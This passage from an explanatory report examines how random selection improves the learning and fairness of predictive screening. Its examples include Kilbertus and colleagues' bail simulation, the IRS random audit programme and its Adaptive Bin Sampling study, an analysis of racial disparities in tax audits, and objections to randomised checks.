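An applicant with a score of −1 then has a 27% chance of getting a loan, one with −3 about 5%, and one with −5 less than 1%. The lottery never denies a loan to an applicant the model scores as a good risk.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, which show who was rearrested within two years. In each of 200 rounds, a simulated decision-maker released some people, saw whether they were rearrested, and retrained. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but after 100 rounds the exploring policies had the higher average payoff, even with the losses from their early experiments included. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between white and other offenders.

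The experiment does not isolate the effect of randomness, because the policies were also trained for different objectives. The fixed threshold used a model trained to predict rearrest, while the exploring policies were trained to maximise the payoff directly, which could account for some of their advantage. The simulation also drew from the same group of people in every round, so what the policies learned in early rounds stayed valid. An insurer that retrained monthly would need more than eight years to complete 100 rounds, and fraudsters would have changed their methods by then. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the Florida records probably have selective labels too.

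### Random tax audits in the United States

The longest-running evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Its operational audits target returns that seem likely to contain errors, while its National Research Program audits a random sample. The program samples some types of taxpayer at higher rates and uses weights to correct for this. Examiners check the sampled returns almost line by line. The agency uses the results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, which it projected at $688 billion for 2021.

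The random audits also supply training data for a risk model that helps select operational audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the agency does not train this model on operational audits. This prevents a retraining loop, just as the French benefits agency's reliance on random checks does.

The programme has shrunk a great deal. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives these approximate sample sizes:

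| Tax year | Research audits | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with new AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI models, across the population |
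| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 across the population, 2,500 aimed at high risk |

The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources. Its new method draws two samples. For the first, a model groups returns by how much the agency might learn from them about new or recently unseen kinds of error, and the agency selects at random within each group. Every return has some chance of selection, so this sample provides overlap while also searching for unfamiliar cases. The second sample consists of returns with a high predicted tax change and cannot represent the population by itself.

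With the same sampling design, cutting a sample from 14,200 to 1,500 would roughly triple the random error in its estimates. The new design may recover some of that precision overall, but it covers some groups much less thoroughly. The old samples included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, and the new ones include fewer than 500. To compensate, the agency is looking for ways to combine random and operational audits. This would bring selective labels back into its estimates unless it corrected for how it chose the operational cases.

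Random selection also does not correct for errors that examiners overlook. The IRS statistically adjusts for these undetected errors. The adjustment raised its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, so almost half of the estimate depends on a model of what examiners miss. GAO criticised the agency for not analysing why the adjustment is so large. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different potential problems.

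The agency now has fewer people to do this work, having lost more than 30% of its revenue agents, according to Brookings' *Tax compliance and enforcement*. Meanwhile, its inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, though most were still in development (GAO, 2026). The published follow-up to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) records that by May 2025 the IRS had paused work on a process for validating its new sampling models because of competing priorities.

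The results of random audits also go out of date. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that tax gap projections for 2022 still relied on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for later filing patterns. Adjusting old results in this way cannot reveal a new form of evasion.

### Raising revenue and measuring the gap together

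Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure the tax gap. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population of taxpayers whose true errors were known. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and learned the results a year later. For the first two years, it chose all of them at random.

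Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is an adjustable version of risk-proportional selection:

1. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. A formula exaggerates or flattens the differences between these predictions. A setting called α controls how strongly the method favours high-risk returns.
3. The method groups returns with similar values into bins.
4. It repeatedly draws a bin, with a probability proportional to the bin's average value, and then picks a return from that bin with equal chances.
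5. It weights each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection to estimate the population average.

The agency can also set a minimum chance for each bin, which limits the size of the weights. The table shows results averaged over 20 versions of the simulation. Bias is the average error in the estimated population average, and spread is the standard deviation of the error.

| Selection | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found no change |
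|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Some random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Some random, estimate from random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

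Adding some random selection reduced revenue very little. The confidence intervals for every method except all-random selection overlap, so it isn't clear that choosing the highest predictions raised the most revenue. But that approach misestimated the tax gap by 16% on average, which an agency that looked only at revenue would not have noticed. The error arose because the agency applied a model trained mostly on suspicious returns to all taxpayers.

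A single unbiased estimate could be far off. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error is about 25% for the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and about 19% for selecting only the highest predictions. Combining some random selection with a model-based estimate was the most accurate, at about 10%. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider an estimate unacceptable for many public agencies if it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. Their position makes more sense over several years, because averaging reduces the spread but not the bias if errors are independent from year to year. Two years would then be enough for the adaptive method to match selecting only the highest predictions.

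Choosing only the cases with the highest predictions brought in high revenue, which agrees with the theory that varied cases can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. But the agency in this simulation started with data from two years of random audits, which an insurer that has only reviewed suspicious claims would not have.

### What random audits revealed about race

Random audits can also show why a selection system treats groups differently. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 operational audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit.

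One possible explanation is that Black claimants underreported more tax. Operational audits alone can't test this, because their labels are selective. The researchers therefore added 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used Bayes' rule:

P(audited | group, amount) = P(amount | audited, group) × P(audited | group) / P(amount | group)

Here "amount" is how much tax a person underreported. The operational audits provide the first term on the right, and the random audits provide the last. Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

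The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other rules for selecting claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. They could see what audits under each rule would have found, even for returns the IRS would never have chosen.

| Basis for selecting claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual operational audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
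| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The disparity reverses if the target is total underreporting. The largest amounts come from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately non-Black. A rule that targets overclaimed credits tends to select people who wrongly claimed a child, an error that the audits found more often among Black claimants. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but the simulated rule based on predicted overclaimed credits closely matches the actual audit rates. According to public documents, the IRS's main programme for these audits targets ineligible credit claims.

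Most of the disparity among claimants therefore seems to come from what the IRS chose to look for. Retraining the same model on more representative labels would not remove it. Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The share of such audits would rise from 3% to 93%, making the average audit roughly ten times as expensive. The average underreporting found would rise from $5,952 to $10,164 per audit.

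### Objections to random selection

Random investigation burdens people who have given no cause for suspicion. In the IRS simulation, 53% of purely random audits found no change worth at least $200, compared with 37% when the agency chose the taxpayers with the highest predictions. An audit can be stressful, and the IRS usually freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during one. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits that find nothing can make people less compliant later.

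Random reviews replace other reviews, many of which also fall on honest people, so the added burden is only the difference between the two. If the insurer moves 50 reviews a month from the bottom of its list to a uniform lottery, over ten months those 500 reviews fall on about 494 honest claimants instead of 375, an increase of about 119. A lottery also spreads the burden evenly, while a model's false alarms can fall repeatedly on the same group, such as people who recently moved house. The insurer can reduce the burden by paying randomly selected claims on time and checking them afterwards, at the risk of having to recover money from fraudulent claimants.

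An organisation that screens payments or loans learns by letting some bad cases through. Suppose an online shop blocks 1,000 payments a month, averaging €100, and releases a random 5% of them. If 30 of the 50 released payments are fraudulent, the shop loses about €3,000 but gains 20 genuine sales. It also learns that its blocks are right about 60% of the time, give or take 14 percentage points. The shop could reduce its losses by releasing expensive payments less often, and give the ones it does release larger weights in the estimate to compensate. If it never releases payments above a certain value, it has no overlap for them, and its estimate covers only the cheaper ones.

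Tax and colleagues called this kind of control group a common remedy, but public evidence about what payment firms lose and learn from such groups is thin compared with the evidence on tax audits. A shop also has to stop fraudsters from retrying until a payment gets through. It can make one random draw per card or account instead of per payment, so that repeated attempts get the same result. This is less effective against someone with hundreds of stolen cards.

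Investigators may object that random cases waste their time, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected. Finding six frauds in 500 claims is a poor result for people whose job is to catch fraud, but the insurer benefits mainly from learning that it misses more fraud than it catches. Managers can also mix random cases into the ordinary queue without marking them, as the British benefits department does. Otherwise investigators might treat them less seriously, and the sample would understate what the model misses.

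Law and ethics rule out some experiments. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin toss and say that any randomness in criminal justice needs a wider ethical debate. Courts can instead learn something from existing differences between judges. A lottery that can only make decisions more lenient, like the loan lottery in which good applicants still get their loans, is easier to defend to the person affected. In bail, however, someone the lottery releases may harm other people.

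US law requires agencies to estimate improper payments, which in effect obliges the IRS to audit some tax credit claims at random. Under federal guidance from 2018, agencies were supposed to produce statistically valid estimates with a margin of error of three percentage points or less, though a 2021 revision gave them more discretion. If a quarter of claims were improper, a simple random sample would need about 800 claims to meet the 2018 standard, but the redesigned IRS sample includes fewer than 500 a year.
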